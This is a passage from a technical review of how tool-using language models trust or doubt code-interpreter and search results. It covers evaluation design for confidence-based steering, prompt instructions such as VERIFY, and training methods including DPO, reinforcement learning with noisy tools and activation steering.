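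Feng and colleagues averaged 32 runs of ReTool-32B at the same temperature and sampling setting that Xu and colleagues used. Their 67.0% is therefore a much steadier estimate than 53.3%, and steering shows no gain over it on AIME 2024.

However, Li and colleagues report exactly the same unsteered scores for ToRL-7B as Xu and colleagues on MATH-500, OlympiadBench and AIME 2024. Developers may also publish their best version of a model or allow longer answers. Still, differences between two laboratories' setups can clearly change scores by as much as many of the gains from steering, so the steered and unsteered runs need to share one setup.

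It isn't certain that Xu and colleagues ran ToRL-7B without steering themselves. Their five unsteered scores are identical to those in *VerlTool*, including an AMC score of 65.0 that differs from the one the model's developers reported. A careful rerun at temperature 0 could also reproduce all five. If Xu and colleagues instead copied the scores, the gain for ToRL-7B includes the effects of every difference between the two setups as well as the effect of steering.

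### Tokens and time

Xu and colleagues also measured efficiency for four of the models. Their text and their table disagree. The text puts the savings at 5% to 9% of tokens and 9% to 28% of time, while the table gives 5% to 11% and 6% to 14%. The conference version and the earlier version contain the same mismatch. The percentages in the table agree with the averages printed beside them, so they are the safer ones to use:

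| Model | Tokens per question, unsteered | Tokens, steered | Change in tokens | Change in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective TIR-7B | 1,275 | 1,210 | −5% | −9% |
| SimpleTIR-7B | 2,835 | 2,579 | −9% | −12% |
| ReTool-32B | 2,185 | 1,970 | −10% | −14% |
| SimpleTIR-32B | 2,058 | 1,837 | −11% | −6% |

Steering could plausibly save tokens, since a model that accepts a right answer can stop checking it. Token use fell on average but rose on some benchmarks. Effective TIR-7B used 30% fewer tokens on MATH-500 but about 7% more on both Minerva and OlympiadBench, so a developer whose users ask hard questions might not save any tokens.

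Xu and colleagues describe the times as averages per question, but Effective TIR-7B took 241 seconds on MATH-500 and 78 on AMC, although its AMC answers were longer. The times appear to be for running a whole problem set at once. If so, they are a poor guide to how long one user waits for an answer.

### What to compare steering with

An unsteered run can show that the whole package of pause, score and prompt changes accuracy. It can't show that the score is responsible. For that, a reader would want four more conditions:

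| Condition | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Always insert the trust prompt | Whether rethinking low-scoring code adds anything |
| Always insert the rethink prompt | Whether trusting high-scoring code adds anything |
| Insert the two prompts at random, in the same proportions as steering | Whether the score picks the right cases |
| Insert a neutral sentence, such as "I will continue from here" | Whether pausing and adding text changes the answers |

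The two extreme thresholds in the sweep partly serve as the "always trust" and "always rethink" conditions for ToRL-7B and ReTool-32B, and both did worse than the thresholds in the middle.

That is also indirect evidence about the score. Take the example from the discussion of thresholds, where always trusting gets 78 problems out of 100 right, always rethinking gets 75.4, and steering gets 81. If the software ignored the score and trusted a random 70% of results, it would get

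0.7 × 78 + 0.3 × 75.4 = 77.2

right on average. With one decision per problem, a random mixture always falls between the two fixed policies. If steering beats both of them, the score must be doing better than chance.

The argument is weaker for real traces, which can contain several runs. A random sequence of prompts might get the model to reconsider once and then settle on an answer, and so beat both fixed policies without using the score. Running the random condition would show whether this happens, and it would take little effort.

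The neutral sentence is useful because interruptions can change a model's input in ways that are easy to miss. *VerlTool* gives an example involving the Qwen2.5 models' tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens. If a code block and its output are joined before being split, the tokens at the boundary can differ from those produced by splitting the two separately. Steering software that rebuilds the text after every pause could therefore change what the model reads, even where it adds no advice.

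The steered and unsteered models also need the same cap on code runs. Li and colleagues found that allowing two runs per attempt instead of one raised the average accuracy of their 1.5B model by about 2 percentage points. If the steered model can run its revised code but the unsteered one has to stop after one run, part of the gain comes from the extra run.

### Instructions that don't depend on a score

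A builder can also give the model one instruction in advance and skip the score. Yang and colleagues tested three such instructions on six models, using the same corrupted interpreter as in their main experiment:

- COMPARE is the baseline instruction from the previous section: check the result against the task's constraints and the model's own knowledge and working.
- VERIFY tells the model that if the result conflicts with any of these, it should run one substantially different check and not just repeat the code.
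- DISCLOSE tells the model to report any unresolved conflict to the user, and to say which value it used and why.

The table shows the averages for the six models. The corrupted results are those with the smaller errors.

| Instruction | Accuracy with correct results | Adoption of corrupted results |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.8% | 40.2% |
| COMPARE | 100.0% | 31.2% |
| VERIFY | 99.9% | 30.4% |
| DISCLOSE | 99.9% | 38.6% |

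VERIFY and COMPARE each cut adoption by about a quarter without lowering accuracy when the interpreter worked. Yang and colleagues compared the same problems with and without each instruction, and the 95% interval for the reduction was 8.0 to 11.5 points for VERIFY and 7.3 to 10.6 for COMPARE. The small reduction from DISCLOSE could be due to chance, given the number of comparisons they made. But DISCLOSE is mainly meant to inform the user, so adoption is not the best measure of it.

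The logarithm example from the corruption tests shows why a different check can catch an error that a rerun misses. If the false result, 8.456, were correct, raising 2.5 to that power would give 637.1, but the faulty interpreter prints about 2,780.

The effects varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. VERIFY cut adoption by GPT-5.4-nano from 60.4% to 31.3%, while COMPARE cut it only to 53.3%. COMPARE worked better for GPT-5.4-mini, cutting adoption from 48.8% to 23.7%, compared with 41.3% under VERIFY. Gemma-4-31B and Muse-Glimmer-30B, which adopted the fewest corrupted numbers to begin with, didn't improve with either instruction. The benefit also depended on the calculation. With VERIFY, adoption fell from 21.6% to 8.0% for addition but only from 66.6% to 58.7% for logarithms.

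The two experiments measured different things, so their results don't show that VERIFY beats confidence-triggered steering. Xu and colleagues measured final accuracy when the code was sometimes wrong but the interpreter always returned its true output. Yang and colleagues mostly measured how often models used a correct number after the software had changed it to a wrong one. Their programs were one line long and accuracy was near 100%, so their experiment was unlikely to reveal unwarranted doubt. On harder problems, the same instruction might make a model reject correct results.

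The corruption tests showed that lower adoption does not guarantee more right answers. Yang and colleagues report adoption of the corrupted results under the three instructions, but not accuracy with them. In a separate experiment, they altered Gemma-4-31B's activations to make it more skeptical. At one setting, adoption fell from 28% to 25%, while accuracy with corrupted results fell from 17% to 7%.

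Xu and colleagues never tested corrupted results. Because code confidence does not depend on the code's output, steering could make a model adopt corrupted results more often than it would without steering, and nobody has measured how much more often.

### Rejecting a result requires something to fall back on

Zhang and colleagues tested two other simple repairs, a skeptical prompt and repeated queries. They tested them on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents, and not on code. The tool was a search, and the experimenters corrupted 30%, 50% or 70% of what it returned. The table gives the change in F1, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely an answer's words match the reference:

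| Repair | Model | 30% corrupted | 50% corrupted | 70% corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptical prompt | Qwen2.5-7B | +4.9 | +2.9 | +5.7 |
| Skeptical prompt | Llama-3.1-8B | +3.2 | +4.6 | +1.4 |
| Repeated queries | Qwen2.5-7B | +0.5 | +3.6 | +5.9 |
| Repeated queries | Llama-3.1-8B | −1.7 | −3.3 | −4.8 |

The skeptical prompt warned the models that their tool might be unreliable, much like the disclaimer Sun and colleagues tested with a broken calculator in 2024. The prompt helped both models a little, but much less than constantly misleading searches hurt them.

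For repeated queries, the software ran each search twice and compared the words in the two results. If they overlapped enough, the model received the result. Otherwise it received a message that the search had found nothing.

With Qwen2.5-7B, this filter never let a corrupted result through, but it accepted only 51% of results at 30% corruption, 23% at 50%, and 8% at 70%. Those rates are close to the chance that two independent searches are both clean (49%, 25% and 9%), so the software apparently discarded a clean result whenever the other one was corrupted.

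The effect of rejecting search results depended on how well the model could answer without them. With no search results, Qwen2.5-7B scored 22.3 and Llama-3.1-8B scored 2.9. When the filter rejected a result, Qwen could sometimes answer from memory, but Llama rarely could, and it lost good evidence along with the bad.

The same thing happened within a single model. At 70% corruption, the filter raised Qwen's success rate by 50.0 points on the 60 questions it could answer without any search results, and lowered it by 5.4 points on the other 240. The 50-point gain is probably inflated, because Zhang and colleagues chose those 60 questions by the model's success in almost the same situation. When they used a separate memory test to divide the questions, the success rate rose by 27.4 points in the first group and fell by 1.3 points in the second. They treat this as evidence of a direction, not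 proof, because the results didn't consistently meet the standard they had set in advance.

The principle should also apply to code, where a model can often redo a short calculation but not a long search. The filter would not work there, because a buggy program usually prints the same wrong number when it is run again.

### Testing the difference

The right way to compare two conditions is to run both on the same problems and look at the answers that changed. Suppose a model attempts 300 problems with and without steering:

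| | Right with steering | Wrong with steering |
|---|---|---|
| **Right without steering** | 150 | 15 |
| **Wrong without steering** | 30 | 105 |

Accuracy rises from 165/300 (55%) to 180/300 (60%). McNemar's test uses only the 45 problems whose outcome changed, because the other 255 don't help determine which condition is better. Of the 45, 30 became correct and 15 became incorrect. If steering made no difference, each would be equally likely to change in either direction, and the chance of a split at least this uneven, whichever direction it favored, would be about 3.6%. This is below the usual 5% limit.

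The same five-point gain can be much less convincing. If steering fixed 60 answers and broke 45, accuracy would still rise by 15 problems, but a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 17% of the time. Xu and colleagues publish only totals, which can't distinguish the two cases.

The totals can still help show whether luck is a plausible explanation for a gain. With steering, ReTool-32B solved five more AMC problems, a gain of 12.5 points. Even if it lost none that it had solved before, luck alone would produce a 5-to-0 split in either direction 6.25% of the time, so the gain isn't convincing by itself. On Minerva, SimpleTIR-7B went from 82 right answers to 127. In the least favorable case, it lost all 82 and gained 127 others, but luck alone would still produce a split at least that uneven only about 0.2% of the time. Luck is therefore a poor explanation for the Minerva gain,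 though a difference in setup or grading could explain it.

If steering corrects 8% of answers and makes 4% wrong, for a net gain of four percentage points, an evaluation needs about 590 problems to have an 80% chance of detecting the gain with McNemar's test at the 5% significance level.

A fair test of a steering system would follow this checklist:

1. Choose the threshold and the wording of the prompts on one set of problems, then freeze them and measure accuracy on another.
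2. Run the unsteered model again instead of copying a published score. Use the same model version, instructions, sandbox, token limit, cap on runs and grader in every condition.
3. Give every condition the same problems. Besides the steered and unsteered runs, include always trusting, always rethinking, random prompts, a neutral sentence, and a fixed instruction such as VERIFY.
4. If the model samples its tokens, run each problem several times and treat the problem, not the run, as the unit of evidence. Yang and colleagues do this by resampling whole problems, with all their runs, to calculate their intervals.
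5. Report how many answers steering fixed and how many it broke, with McNemar's test, for each problem set and for all problems together.
6. Repeat the test with corrupted results and with no results. Report accuracy as well as adoption.
7. Include problems on which the model's own code is wrong, and report unwarranted doubt and unwarranted trust separately, each as a share of the cases where it could have occurred.
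8. Count the tokens, the runs and the time that one user waits, including any traces that hit a limit.

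## Training a model to weigh results better

Training can change how a model treats execution results without relying on prompts that the surrounding software must keep inserting. For some builders, it is the only option. A builder who can't see token probabilities or add text in the middle of a response may still be able to fine-tune the model, as Fatahi Bayat and colleagues did with GPT-4.1, whose weights OpenAI doesn't release. Training may also help when a model ignores the trust prompt, a problem Xu and colleagues acknowledge.

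Steering adds a pause and some text to every run, while training takes a lot of compute, but only once. In *R1-Code-Interpreter*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) used about 1,845 GPU hours of reinforcement learning to train a model with 14 billion parameters. If the trained model saved one second of GPU time per question, it would have to answer about 6.6 million questions to make up for the training time. Fine-tuning on a few hundred examples takes far less compute.

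A trainer also knows the right answers, which a live system doesn't. In *START*, Li, Xue and colleagues (2025) inserted hints into models' reasoning, such as a suggestion to check the approach with Python. When they added hints to existing traces, 33.0% of the wrong answers became right and 10.4% of the right ones became wrong. By the break-even formula for rethinking, such hints raise accuracy only if fewer than 0.330 / (0.330 + 0.104), or about 76%, of the answers are right to begin with. A live system has to accept both kinds of change, but for their training data, Li, Xue and colleagues kept only the traces in which a hint had turned a wrong answer into a right one.

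Training on those traces usually worked better than inserting the hints. Training raised QwQ-32B-Preview's accuracy by 14.0 points on AMC 2023, 14.8 on AIME 2024 and 7.1 on AIME 2025, compared with 12.5, 10.0 and 13.3 for hints alone. The hints mostly got the model to use the interpreter at all, so we can learn little about trust from this comparison.

### Training out needless rechecking

In *Teaching Language Models to Reason with Tools*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) describe CoRT, a training method that does target trust in code results. They had DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, solve mathematics problems with Python, and noticed two wasteful habits. In what they call "delayed code computation", the model works through a long calculation in text and runs code only afterwards. In "code result distrust", it gets a result from the interpreter and then redoes the calculation in text.

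To make examples without these habits, the researchers inserted hints while the model was reasoning. When it started a tedious calculation, they added a remark that Python could simplify the work, followed by the marker that opens a code block. When it started to recheck Python's arithmetic, they added "We don't need to doubt the accuracy of python calculations". They kept its checks of the code's logic. On one AIME problem, the hints saved about 5,000 tokens.

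Li, Tang and colleagues first had language models place the hints, but the models weren't precise enough, so the researchers placed them by hand in 30 problems. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on the 30 traces and had it attempt another 820 problems several times each. They then removed every attempt that had a wrong final answer or showed either habit. Finally, they fine-tuned the original model again on 830 examples, made up of the remaining attempts and the first 30 traces.

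Reinforcement learning was too expensive at that size, so the researchers used it only on a 1.5B model, after training the small model to imitate the large one. An attempt earned 1 for a right answer and lost 0.1 if all its code failed to run. Without the penalty, the small model's accuracy on AIME 2024 was 38.3% instead of 41.0%, and a penalty of 0.5 also made results worse. The penalty encourages code that runs, but it doesn't teach the model to judge what the code prints.

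For comparison, they trained a simpler variant on 800 traces that began with a general suggestion to solve the problem with Python. That suggestion had raised the share of DeepSeek-R1's responses with code from 50% to 90%, but it did nothing about delay or distrust. The table gives average accuracy on five sets of mathematics problems:

| Model size | Starting model, no tool | Simpler variant | Variant trained against delay and distrust |
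|---|---|---|---|
| 32B | 77.5% | 81.8% | 81.3% |
| 1.5B, after reinforcement learning | 48.1% | 58.3% | 56.4% |

The variant trained against the two habits was slightly less accurate at both sizes. But on AIME 2024, the 32B version used 40% to 50% fewer tokens than the simpler variant. The 30 hand-edited traces were enough to produce much of this effect. A 32B model trained on them alone used about 30% fewer tokens than the starting model and was about as accurate (77.8%).

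Training against distrust made the model more efficient but no more accurate than the simpler variant. This is probably because these models usually rechecked a correct result and then accepted it, which wasted tokens without changing the answer. A model with many Tool Ignored cases could gain more accuracy from the same training.

It isn't clear how much of the saving came from less distrust, because the researchers trained out both habits together. Also, only one of the 32B variants went through a second round of training on its own filtered traces. The models' use of code did change. The simpler variant mostly ran code to verify something it had already worked out in text (Li, Tang and colleagues put the share at 68.2% in one passage and 82.4% in another), while the share for the other variant was 48.9%.

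*Teaching Language Models to Think in Code* (2026) also criticizes running code only to confirm a finished derivation. It trains a model to write one short plan and then do all its reasoning in code blocks. Such a model has fewer answers of its own to compare with the code's results, so it should encounter fewer conflicts. But it also writes less reasoning in prose, which could have shown that a program solves the wrong problem.

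### What a reward for the final answer teaches

Reinforcement learning can produce some of the same changes without hand-edited traces. Feng and colleagues trained ReTool with a reward for the final answer alone. During training, its average response shrank from about 10,000 tokens to 6,000, and code appeared earlier in the response. They attribute the initial drop in length to code replacing long written calculations. In *Learning to Use Tools*, Xu and Wang (2026) also rewarded only final answers, training a model that could use a calculator to solve a number puzzle called Countdown. Reinforcement learning raised pass@1 from 35.8% after fine-tuning to 66.0%.

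Models can also learn to check their own programs this way. Chen, Liu and colleagues trained models on 107 kinds of reasoning and planning task. After fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the 14B model's accuracy on 37 other kinds rose from 44.1% to 72.4%. In one example, the model had to rearrange stacks of blocks. Its first program ran out of time, so it wrote a faster search, which returned a list of moves. It then wrote another program to simulate the moves and confirm that they reached the goal. This is a good check because it tests the result against the task's rules instead of repeating the search. Such checks became much more common during reinforcement learning, although they were not explicitly rewarded.

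We can see which habits the reward can correct by working through how it is used in training. Chen, Liu and colleagues used an algorithm called GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same problem. Apart from some small adjustments, it scores each attempt by subtracting the group's average reward from the attempt's own reward, then encourages attempts with positive scores and discourages those with negative ones. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns 0. If four of five attempts accept a correct result and answer correctly, while the fifth ignores the result and answers wrongly, the average reward is 0.8. The four attempts score +0.2 each and the fifth scores −0.8, so training discourages ignoring the result.

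If the fifth attempt instead rechecks the result and then answers correctly, all five attempts score zero, so training doesn't discourage the rechecking. Chen, Liu and colleagues subtract 0.1 from attempts with more than six turns, but that affects only the longest ones, whereas CoRT's filter catches needless rechecking directly.

The reward also does little to teach a model when to doubt the sandbox. In training, the model sees many wrong results from its own faulty programs, so it can learn to doubt its code. But a reliable sandbox always returns what the program printed, so the model gets no practice with altered outputs. If one run in 100,000 had a silent fault, 400,000 training runs would include only about four. Accepting the output of a simple, correct program would almost always earn the reward, and printing 1 + 1 to test the interpreter would almost never help. This may be one reason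 models so often accepted altered outputs in the corruption tests, though those tests can't confirm it.

Results from another tool suggest that models mostly learn to keep tool use from making their answers worse. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) examines models that can zoom in on part of an image. Training mainly removed errors the tool had caused on problems the model could already solve, and did less to correct the model's other failures. In 37 of the 99 persistent failures where the model had used the tool, the zoomed image contained the evidence it needed.

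Adding wrong results to the fine-tuning examples isn't enough to fill the gap. When Chen, Liu and colleagues added an equal number of traces with wrong answers to those with right ones, performance fell and became less stable. Fine-tuning trains a model to imitate its examples, so the model can't learn from a bad trace what to avoid.

### Learning from a better and a worse solution

Preference training can use bad examples because it presents them as bad. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model on pairs of responses, making the preferred one more probable relative to the rejected one.

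Fatahi Bayat and colleagues used DPO to reduce Tool-Induced Myopia, in which a model substitutes a program's output for an argument. For the preferred solutions, they told GPT-4.1 to treat code and its results "only as helpful hints" and derive the answer mathematically. For the rejected solutions, they had GPT-4.1 rewrite part of each preferred one so that it relied on tool output and skipped steps. Both solutions in a pair kept the same intermediate and final results, so the model being trained couldn't tell them apart by whether the answer was correct.

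They tested the trained model on the same 1,000 competition problems as before. They also tested the instruction alone, without training:

| Version of GPT-4.1 | Correct answers | Reference steps missing | Comparisons won against the untrained tool version | Step-by-step score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No interpreter | 24.6% | 48.1% | 54.4% | 88.6% |
| Interpreter, untrained | 27.0% | 49.9% | – | 85.9% |
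| Interpreter and instruction | 25.1% | 49.4% | 52.7% | 82.9% |
| Interpreter and DPO | 27.6% | 46.6% | 58.2% | 83.3% |

DPO improved the solutions' arguments on two of the three measures, but the step-by-step score fell. Accuracy with DPO was 3.0 points higher than without the interpreter, but the interpreter alone accounts for 2.4 of those points. The remaining 0.6 points are six problems out of 1,000, which could easily be luck. The instruction improved the arguments less than DPO did and erased most of the interpreter's accuracy gain.

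This training also wouldn't teach a model to spot a wrong number. Both solutions in a pair contain the same results, so the model learns to use a result in an argument but gets no practice deciding whether to accept it.

### Training on false search results

Yang and colleagues did train models to resist false results, but they used web search for both training and testing. They compared four methods:

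- Fine-tuning used 194 successful traces with correct search results.
- Fine-tuning with recoveries added 64 traces in which Qwen3-30B had resisted a false result.
- DPO used 327 pairs of responses to the same false result, and preferred the one that resisted it.
- Reinforcement learning used 452 questions, each with correct and false results, and rewarded right answers in both cases.

The table shows the change in adoption of plausible false answers, in percentage points, with the change in accuracy on correct results in brackets. A good method would lower adoption without lowering accuracy.

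| Method | Qwen3-30B | GPT-OSS-20B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | −1.2 (−1.2) | +12.1 (−11.0) | −6.1 (−7.2) |
| Fine-tuning with recoveries | −4.5 (−2.2) | +9.7 (−8.9) | +4.4 (−3.6) |
| DPO | −4.8 (−1.7) | −1.4 (−0.7) | −1.1 (−0.2) |
| Reinforcement learning | −2.5 (−0.7) | +2.4 (+0.2) | +0.8 (0.0) |

These changes are small for models that adopted between 67% and 83% of the false answers before training. Only DPO lowered adoption for all three models, and the reduction was clearly more than chance only for Qwen3-30B, with a 95% interval from 0.6 to 8.8 points.

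Fine-tuning harmed GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma-4-31B most, perhaps because Qwen3-30B had written all the examples. A model that imitates another model's traces can learn habits that work poorly for it. In reinforcement learning, each model learned from its own attempts, and accuracy barely changed.

Yang and colleagues also tried distillation on Gemma-4-12B. The model wrote its own answers, and a teacher model supplied a training signal for each token. In three versions, between 10% and 80% of the training contexts contained false results. Accuracy with correct results fell from 93.1% to between 58.6% and 73.0%, while adoption rose slightly, from 79.1% to between 80.6% and 82.2%. The distilled models encountered the false answer on far fewer questions, so the adoption rates are less certain than the loss of accuracy.

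A single instruction did better than most of this training. VERIFY, an instruction to make one different check when a result conflicts with the model's prior knowledge, lowered adoption in web search by 6.2 points for Qwen3-30B, 11.3 for GPT-OSS-20B and 0.3 for Gemma-4-31B. Accuracy with correct results changed by at most half a point. The comparison is rough because the training and prompting experiments used separate evaluations, but a builder should try the instruction first.

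More training might work better, since each of these experiments used only a few hundred questions or examples. It is also unusually hard for a model to learn to resist bad results in search, because it often has nothing else to rely on.

### Changing the model's activations

Yang and colleagues used the code interpreter to test activation steering, which changes a model's activations (the internal numbers it computes as it writes) without changing its weights. They measured the average difference in activations between corrupted and correct results on 200 arithmetic problems and used it as a direction. On 100 other problems, they added a multiple of that direction to the activations, starting when the first result came back. They hoped this would make the model respond as if the result looked corrupted.

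| Model | Strength | Adoption of corrupted results | Accuracy with corrupted results | Accuracy with correct results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 0 | 58% | 23% | 100% |
| | 0.25 | 45% | 29% | 100% |
| | 1 | 3% | 2% | 10% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0 | 46% | 28% | 100% |
| | 0.25 | 42% | 29% | 99% |
| | 1 | 31% | 27% | 87% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0 | 28% | 17% | 100% |
| | 0.25 | 25% | 7% | 99% |
| | 1 | 23% | 10% | 24% |

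Models usually adopted fewer results but rarely became more accurate. The best case was Qwen3-30B at a strength of 0.25, which solved six more problems out of 100 when results were corrupted and still solved every problem when they were correct. At full strength, the same model adopted almost no results and solved almost no problems, even with a working interpreter.

For GPT-OSS-20B, doubt mostly replaced wrong answers with missing ones. When the strength increased from 0 to 1, adoption fell by 15 problems, while the number of runs without a usable final answer rose from 23 to 41.

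The direction also doesn't represent the same thing in every model. Reversing it at a strength of 0.25 raised Qwen3-30B's adoption from 58% to 86%, as one would expect if the direction represented doubt. But reversing it at a strength of 0.5 raised Gemma-4-31B's accuracy with corrupted results from 17% to 36% and left adoption almost unchanged. So a direction that separates good results from bad ones won't necessarily make a model handle them better.

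### Practice with unreliable tools

Another approach is to make the tools unreliable during reinforcement learning, so that the model has to cope with bad results to earn its reward. *Learning to Act under Noise* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) did this for agents that handle tasks such as shop orders and deliveries. Some tool results were errors, and others were cut short, padded with irrelevant details or wrong. The simulated users could also be vague or change their minds.

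The model made 64 attempts at each task, at most half of them with noise. Training began without noise and added more whenever the success rate with noise came within five points of the rate without it. The algorithm also scored the clean and noisy attempts separately. Suppose eight of ten clean attempts succeed and two of ten noisy ones do. If all 20 shared one average, 0.5, every success would score +0.5. With separate averages, a clean success scores +0.2 and a noisy one +0.8, so the model learns most from the few attempts that coped with the noise. (The algorithm then rescales the scores within each group.)

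These are the success rates of an 8B model on delivery tasks:

| Training | Test with noise | Test without noise |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.75% | 13.75% |
| Reinforcement learning without noise | 16.00% | 21.25% |
| Noise in every attempt | 13.25% | 14.75% |
| Noise in some attempts, increased gradually | 21.50% | 22.25% |

Adding noise gradually helped even when the tools worked, but adding it to every attempt removed most of the benefit of training. The full method also beat ordinary reinforcement learning on the other five kinds of task and with a 32B model. But the experiment mixes wrong results with errors, truncated output and difficult users, so it can't show whether the model learned to recognize a wrong value. The tests didn't include mathematics or code.

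Other work concentrates on faults that the model can see. *Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO* (2026) turns execution errors into extra practice at recovering from them. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) describes training in which tools randomly returned unavailability errors. A 3B model tolerated low failure rates, but its performance dropped clearly when the rate reached 10%. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) leaves plausible but incorrect results for future work.

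Training may also help less than giving the model current information about its tools. In *Bench2Robust* (2026), reinforcement learning with injected tool failures raised a 4B model's two scores on held-out tasks from 20.1% to 26.4% and from 31.9% to 38.8%. When the trained model also received context that the system updated from one task to the next, the scores rose to 40.8% and 45.5%.

Noisy training can teach a model to distrust a working code interpreter, because the model learns how often the interpreter fails in training. Suppose 10% of training results are corrupted and the model's own arithmetic is wrong 10% of the time. When the two disagree and exactly one is right, each is equally likely to be wrong. A model that learned to keep its own answer in half of these conflicts would do the same with a working interpreter. It would then get about 5% of problems wrong by rejecting correct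 results.

A better training environment would let the model test whether its interpreter is faulty. In the earlier logarithm example, a model that prints 1 + 1 and gets 2.4 can work out the factor and recover the right answer, 8.456 / 1.2 = 7.047. If it gets 2, it has good reason to accept the original result. A reward for the final answer would then favor checking over general suspicion. The faults would have to vary, or the model might learn only this one check, and the training set should include problems where the model's own program is wrong. This design is untested, so anyone who tries it should measure how often the model doubts correct results from a working interpreter as well as how often it accepts wrong results from a corrupted one.
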